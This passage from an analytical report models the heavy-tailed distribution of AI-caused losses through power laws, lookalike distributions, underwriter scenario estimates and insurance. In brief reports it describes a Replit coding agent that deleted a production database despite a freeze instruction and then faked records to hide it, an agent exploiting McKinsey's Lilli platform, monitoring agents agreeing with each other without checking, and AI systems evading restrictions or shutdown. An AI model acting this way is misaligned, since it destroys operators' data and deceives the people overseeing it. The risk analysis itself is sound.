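The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with the much more capable models of 2026. It also measured only whether novices could do the work, which affects the number of potential attackers. It did not test whether AI would help an expert cause more harm, which matters more for the cutoff when a disease spreads from person to person.

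### AI-assisted defence

An AI model that finds vulnerabilities for an attacker can also find them for the software's developer, who can then fix them. This reduces the number of successful attacks, but it does less to prevent the largest losses if large organisations take months to install the fixes, because attackers will look for the ones that have not.

Stronger attacks may also partly cancel out better security. Maillart and Sornette found no significant difference in the distribution of breach sizes between companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, despite their different security practices. They suggest that sectors with more tempting data also have better defences, and that these effects roughly balance. If so, AI tools adopted by both attackers and defenders could leave α roughly unchanged.

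A lasting advantage for attackers or defenders would change the exponent, but response times suggest that defenders may find it hard to gain one. Elem and Talmon report that when a few keyholders could halt a cryptocurrency system on their own, they typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes. Committees needed 60 to 90 minutes, and decisions by community vote took days or weeks. AI monitoring could shorten these times, but some thefts are complete within a single block of transactions, before anyone could respond.

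A defence against attacks that fast has to act before the money moves. Elem and Talmon describe a system that simulates every transaction and drops any that would break rules the developers wrote in advance. An attacker can still look for a harmful transaction that the rules allow. Like a limit on hand-offs between agents, a fixed limit on how much money can leave a system in an hour works even if nobody recognises the attack. It fails if the attacker can drain many systems at once through a shared flaw.

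## How far the mechanisms reveal the tail of AI harms

An analyst who wants to infer a tail from a mechanism has to know whether the mechanism's preconditions hold and what eventually stops the growth. Both differ between kinds of AI harm. The table labels an entry "observed" if it is based on real events, "experiment" if researchers have demonstrated it in tests, and "conjecture" if nobody has shown it. If the events did not involve AI, the entry names the field they come from.

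| Kind of harm | Preconditions | What stops growth | Likely tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated errors by one system | Errors do not spread, but users have very different amounts at stake (observed) | The system's permissions and spending limits (observed) | Thin under tight limits, otherwise as heavy as the distribution of amounts at stake (conjecture) |
| Fault in a widely used model | Thousands of companies depend on a few providers (observed) | The number of customers, backups and repairs (observed in other software) | A few very large losses with a maximum that insurers can calculate (conjecture) |
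| Failures among interacting agents | Errors and unsafe behaviour pass from agent to agent (experiment) | Shutdown, or a shortage of unaffected agents (observed) | Power law with a cutoff (conjecture) |
| Criminal misuse | Victims differ greatly in size, and criminals choose among them (observed) | Arrests, payment limits and the size of the victim (observed in cybercrime) | Lognormal or power law (observed in data breaches) |
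| Mass-casualty misuse | AI lets plots become more severe before anyone discovers them (conjecture) | Discovery, technical failure and, for a disease, public health measures (observed in terrorism and epidemics) | Power law or something close to it (observed in terrorism) |
| Loss of control over AI | Agents get around restrictions and act together (observed) | Operators shut the agents down (observed in small incidents) | Unknown, perhaps many small events and a few enormous ones (conjecture) |

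None of the entries in the last column come from measured AI losses. Two come from data breaches and terrorism, so applying them to AI is conjecture.

The tail is hardest to infer for loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and their operators cannot stop them. The incidents of 2026 ended when the agents stopped running or lost access. A future system that could prevent its own shutdown would not be limited in this way, so those incidents would be a poor guide to how much harm it could cause.

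Harms can also move from one row to another. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. They also describe an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an AI platform with over 40,000 users at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours the agent could change Lilli's database, including the instructions that govern Lilli's behavior. One altered instruction could have affected every user, much like a fault in a widely used model.

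The table leaves checks by other agents out of the things that stop growth because such checks may be unreliable. In a study that Trout and colleagues cite, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. But they agreed with each other instead of verifying this independently, which left them overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw.

Each row needs its own estimate, because pooling the losses can hide the heaviest tail. Suppose a year brings 10,000 isolated errors with α = 3 and 10 failures among agents with α = 1.2, each costing at least $1 million. Isolated errors would cause about 94% of the losses above $10 million, but failures among agents would cause about 250 times as many losses above $1 billion. An analyst who fitted one curve to all the losses would get an exponent close to 3 and miss almost all the risk of a billion-dollar loss.

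### The same exponent from different mechanisms

Even a good record of AI losses might not reveal which mechanism produced them. Sornette lists 14 mechanisms that can produce power laws, some of them the same idea under different names, and suggests that power laws may be so common because "many roads lead to them".

An exponent of 1.5 could come from outbreaks that end at 1.5 times the rate at which they grow, from a market in which one new customer in three founds a new supplier, or from groups of attackers that merge and break up. Faster shutdown would thin the tail if the losses came from outbreaks, but it would not change the exponent if they came from merging groups or differences in supplier size.

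A known mechanism does not determine the exponent either. Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponents, but Sornette contrasts such cases with self-organized critical systems, whose exponents often depend on many details of the model.

In the growth model, the exponent α is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate, so an error in either rate changes the estimated tail. Suppose an analyst estimates α at 1.2, but the true value of each rate could be anywhere from half to double its estimate. α could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.8. The chance that a loss exceeds 100 times the threshold is one in four if α is 0.3 and one in 4 billion if it is 4.8.

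A precondition may also hold over only part of the range of losses. Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 1.2 from $1 million to $100 million, but causing a larger loss requires a bank employee's approval, which raises the exponent to 3 above $100 million. A loss above $10 billion then has a probability of about one in 250 million, compared with one in 63,000 if the original law continued. Losses below $100 million would look the same either way. Sornette advises researchers to find out why a power law stops holding at each end of its range. For AI systems, this means looking for limits such as the approval rule before extrapolating.

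Ruling out all five mechanisms would not prove that a tail is thin. Sornette describes his list as incomplete, and it includes less familiar processes. For example, control algorithms that set their parameters from past observations can produce power-law fluctuations. Automated monitors for AI agents might work similarly, although this is speculation. A firm limit on what a system can spend or reach is better evidence of a thin tail than the absence of a known mechanism.

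The answer can also depend on which quantity an analyst measures. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that deaths from pandemics can have an infinite mean while their exponential growth rate has a thin tail. If an event multiplies its starting size by e^R, and the final size follows a power law with exponent α, then

P(R > r) = e^(-αr).

The total growth R therefore follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α. With α = 0.8, R averages 1.25, which corresponds to a 3.5-fold increase. Anyone predicting the final size from this average would expect a modest event, even though the mean size is infinite. But a few events are enough to estimate the average of R, so measuring growth may be more practical than waiting for very large losses.

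### Lookalike distributions

An analyst without AI loss data can borrow a distribution from a comparable process and adjust it. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) calls this a lookalike distribution and describes two ways to build one.

One way is to combine a known body with a small probability of something much worse:

F(t) = (1 - ε)·F_body(t) + ε·F_tail(t).

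Here F(t) is the probability that the loss is at most t. For a warehouse robot, the body could be the distribution of picking times for older machines, and the tail could be a generalized Pareto distribution for rare, severe breakdowns. Experts would choose the breakdown probability ε and the heaviness of the tail, then revise both as they gathered more data on the robot.

The other way is to start with the distribution for the process without AI and refit it by maximum likelihood as AI data arrive. If the fit becomes poor, the analyst switches to a heavier-tailed family.

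Perrier illustrates the approach with an invented supply chain whose three stages are demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. He simulated it with AI in none, some and all of the stages. One set of simulations uses a copula, a function that links several distributions so that their values are correlated. The other uses a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with fixed probabilities.

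| Simulation | Average loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of runs | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, some AI | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula, all AI | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, some AI | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain, all AI | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

The copula results show that the choice of risk measure can mislead. Using AI in all three stages lowers the loss exceeded in 5% of runs but raises the average loss in the worst 5%. A failure with a 2% probability has little effect on the 5% level, however large the loss, so a company that watched only that level would think the system had become safer.

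Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss but makes the tail heavier. He finds both effects in only one of his four comparisons with the no-AI case, the copula simulation with AI in every stage. Using some AI in the copula simulation lowers both the average and the worst losses, while using AI in the Markov simulations raises both.

The heavier tails are also assumptions, since Perrier chose the parameters himself. The lognormal distribution he uses to represent rare, extreme forecasting errors seems to defeat its purpose, because it has an average of 3.7 percentage points, while the ordinary errors of his AI forecaster have an average size of 8.0. Only 0.6% of the supposedly extreme errors exceed 20 points, compared with 4.6% of the ordinary ones. Mixing in a heavier-tailed distribution can therefore make a model look cautious without adding much risk.

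### What justifies a lookalike

A process borrowed as a lookalike should share the AI system's preconditions as well as its subject, and the same things should stop losses from growing in both. Older warehouse machines are a reasonable guide to a robot that breaks down on its own, but a poor one to a thousand robots that share a model, because one fault could stop them all. Data breaches are a plausible lookalike for AI-assisted data theft, since the number of records a victim holds limits the loss in both cases.

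The units must match too, since converting stolen records into money can change the exponent.

New data will correct the body of a lookalike much sooner than its tail. If ε is 2%, an operator needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extreme failure. If ε is one in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 runs, and estimating the exponent would take dozens of such failures.

Goodness-of-fit tests do not solve this problem. If ε is 1%, the extreme failures cannot move the cumulative distribution by more than 0.01 at any point. In the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a gap of 0.01 is significant at the 5% level only with about 18,500 observations. An analyst who kept the non-AI distribution until a test rejected it could therefore overlook a heavy tail for a long time. Until extreme failures occur, any argument for a particular tail has to rest on the mechanism.

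### Scenarios and loss estimates in "Dark Speculation"

A harm that nobody has imagined has no obvious analogue. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for such harms. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. An agency would publish the scenarios with the estimates and then repeat the process.

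The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar. In one request, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time, the quantity of explosive and the wind. No such attack has happened. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people.

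In their model, a scenario that would occur f times a year on average, with an average loss of m, adds f·m to the expected annual loss. An analyst who does not use written scenarios has some probability π of thinking of the event anyway, so that analyst's estimate falls short by an average of

(1 - π)·f·m.

For example, a one-in-200-year event with an average loss of $20 billion adds $100 million a year. If π is 30%, the average shortfall is $70 million.

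This formula compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not with the true risk. If the underwriters' figures are far too high, an analyst who ignored the scenario could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume these errors average out to zero. A shared bias, such as a tendency to overestimate dramatic events, would not average out.

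The model also excludes some of the tails in dispute. It assumes that each kind of catastrophe has a finite mean loss, which rules out an α of 1 or less, and comparing variances requires an α above 2. The proofs use moment-generating functions, which in the usual sense exist only for thin-tailed losses. Carpenter and colleagues cite other research that extends similar models to extreme losses, but their own results don't show how to choose a tail.

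Scenarios can still help with that choice by making explicit what limits the harm from an event. A nerve agent does not spread from person to person as a disease does, so the number of passengers exposed roughly limits the harm. A similar scenario with a contagious disease would need a full distribution of outcomes, whose tail would depend on how fast the disease spread and how soon public health measures stopped it.

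Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may favour scenarios that resemble past events, and that real catastrophes may cluster instead of arriving independently. A misaligned AI system might also avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. Keeping some scenarios secret would help with this but make them harder to share.

### A 10% credence in a heavier tail

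When two mechanisms are plausible, an analyst can give each a credence, or degree of belief, and combine their predictions. Suppose the credence is 90% for α = 3 and 10% for α = 1.2. The probability that a loss exceeds 100 times the threshold is

0.9 × 100^(-3) + 0.1 × 100^(-1.2) = 0.0000009 + 0.000398 ≈ 0.0004.

The heavier tail accounts for 99.8% of this probability, even though the analyst thinks that tail is probably wrong. If the analyst instead averaged the two exponents before calculating the probability, α would be 2.82 and the result would be about 170 times too low.

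The heavier tail has less influence on the average loss. The mean is 1.5 times the threshold for α = 3 and 6 times for α = 1.2. The combined mean is 1.95 times the threshold, and the heavier tail contributes 31% of it. An insurer that sold only policies with low limits could reasonably give the heavier tail less weight than a government preparing for catastrophes would.

A critic could reply that this method lets a weakly supported hypothesis determine the result. Even if the credence in α = 1.2 is cut from 10% to 1%, that hypothesis still accounts for 98% of the probability. Any credence above zero in an α of 0.8 would make the expected loss infinite. Opponents could therefore make almost any new technology look unacceptable by describing a heavy enough tail.

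Carpenter and colleagues discuss a similar danger, that anxious experts will overestimate a catastrophe and cause a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. They warn against adopting the most restrictive policy just because someone has imagined the end of the world. They propose keeping the underwriters separate from the people who write the scenarios, so that the underwriters can be sceptical. But their formal argument assumes that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined calamity grows, and they do not test that assumption.

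It is better to base the credence on evidence about the preconditions. A cascade among a company's agents should get very little credence if the agents cannot exchange messages or use one another's work, and more if they can and logs show that one error often causes another. Describing a heavy tail is not enough to justify giving it a 10% credence.

Ordinary losses can also provide evidence. Suppose the analyst obtains 20 losses above the threshold, and the best estimate of α from them is exactly 3. These losses are about 560 times as probable if α is 3 as if it is 1.2. The analyst's credence in the heavier tail would fall from 10% to 0.02%, and the probability of a loss exceeding 100 times the threshold would fall to about 1.8 in a million.

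This update works only if all the losses follow the same distribution. If instead 90% of losses are of a kind with α = 3 and 10% are of another kind with α = 1.2, a record of the common kind is no evidence about the rare one. The probability that a single loss exceeds 100 times the threshold is 0.0004 either way. Among 1,000 losses, however, the chance that at least one does is 33% if the two kinds are mixed, but only about 10% if all the losses share one unknown exponent.

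Critics of the method also need strong evidence to ignore the heavier tail. In the example, that tail accounts for more than half of the probability unless the analyst is over 99.97% confident that α is 3, and few people could justify that much confidence about a new technology.

A regulator also doesn't have to base every decision on expected losses. A limit on how much money an agent can transfer imposes little burden if the tail is thin and prevents the worst losses if it is heavy. The case for a more burdensome measure, such as a ban, is weaker if it depends entirely on the less likely exponent being correct.

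### Whether a maximum loss solves the problem

One response to an infinite mean is to set an upper limit, since every real loss has one, and calculate an ordinary average.

No disease can kill more people than are alive, but Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that this limit may be too high to affect the data. They studied deaths in 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and found a tail so heavy that the mean appears to be infinite. They add that no model can distinguish data with such a high limit from data with no limit.

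Their solution is to fit a second variable, which they call the dual, that has no upper limit. If H is the world population and L is the smallest death toll in the study, they replace each toll Y with

Z = L - H·ln((H - Y)/(H - L)).

For small death tolls, Z nearly equals Y. With a population of 8 billion, a toll of 80 million becomes about 80.4 million. As Y approaches the whole population, Z goes to infinity. They estimate the tail of Z and then convert it back into deaths, which gives a finite average.

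The average still depends on events that are probably missing from the record. In the earlier example, with α = 0.8 and losses between $1 million and $1 trillion, only about one loss in 1,600 exceeds $10 billion, but these losses make up 72% of the average. A record of 1,000 losses has a 53% chance of containing none of them, so the insurer cannot learn the average from experience, even though it is finite.

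*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) disputes the evidence for a power law. Corral reanalysed the same epidemics and found that distributions that are "not fat-tailed" could explain the data equally well. In this debate, "fat-tailed" means that the tail eventually becomes a power law. A lognormal is not fat-tailed in this sense, but it is still heavy-tailed, and rejecting the power law would not make large epidemics negligible.

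One of the methods in dispute is the mean-excess function, the average amount by which losses above a threshold u exceed that threshold. For an exponential distribution, this average is the same at every threshold. For a power law with α above 1, it rises with the threshold and equals u/(α - 1), so with α = 1.5, losses above $10 million exceed $10 million by an average of $20 million. For a lognormal, the average also rises, but slightly more slowly, and 72 events may be too few to show the difference.

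A cap on losses is much more useful when it is low. In the example with α = 0.8, lowering the cap from $1 trillion to $10 million would reduce the average loss from $75 million to $3.9 million. A company can impose such a cap by limiting an agent's spending, but no comparable limit exists for a pandemic.

Capping one party's loss may also leave the rest to someone else. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that, where governments would have to provide most of the cover. Policy limits therefore protect insurers from an infinite expected loss without reducing the harm to society.

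### Institutions and gradual adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to limit AI harms. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations need time to adapt. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, which would give companies and regulators time to learn from small failures. They favour policies that make society more resilient over attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies.

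Slower adoption would keep fewer agents connected, which would lower the cutoff. If it also halved the rate at which harm grows without changing the stopping rate, the tail exponent would double.

Trout and colleagues give several examples of institutions that reduced harm. In one, anaesthesia deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, after US anaesthesiologists and their insurers began to pool claims. The share of claims for death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%, which suggests accidents became less severe as well as rarer. Better equipment presumably contributed too.

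After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators created a body to inspect one another's plants, and their insurer rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then declined sharply. AI companies could learn faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants. They also report a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors.

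But business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, so individual caution has not made adoption slow overall. Trout and colleagues also think AI agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. They stress that insurers' past successes show what insurers could achieve and are not a forecast, because competition discourages insurers from sharing data and enforcing strict standards.

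Learning from failures also works best for failures that happen often. If a company permanently fixes each type of fault after it first occurs, it will soon eliminate the faults that would otherwise recur every month. It may never see a fault that occurs once a century, even if that fault accounts for most of the expected loss. Near misses and tests can reveal some rare faults in advance, but only if someone thinks to look for them.

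Institutions can also make a large loss worse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aviation until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers and investors pulled out and companies stopped adopting AI.

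The argument from gradual adoption is strongest for errors by systems that hospitals, banks and other regulated organisations deploy. It is weaker for misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for an employer or regulator to approve it. Trout and colleagues expect insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, as they have with cybercrime.
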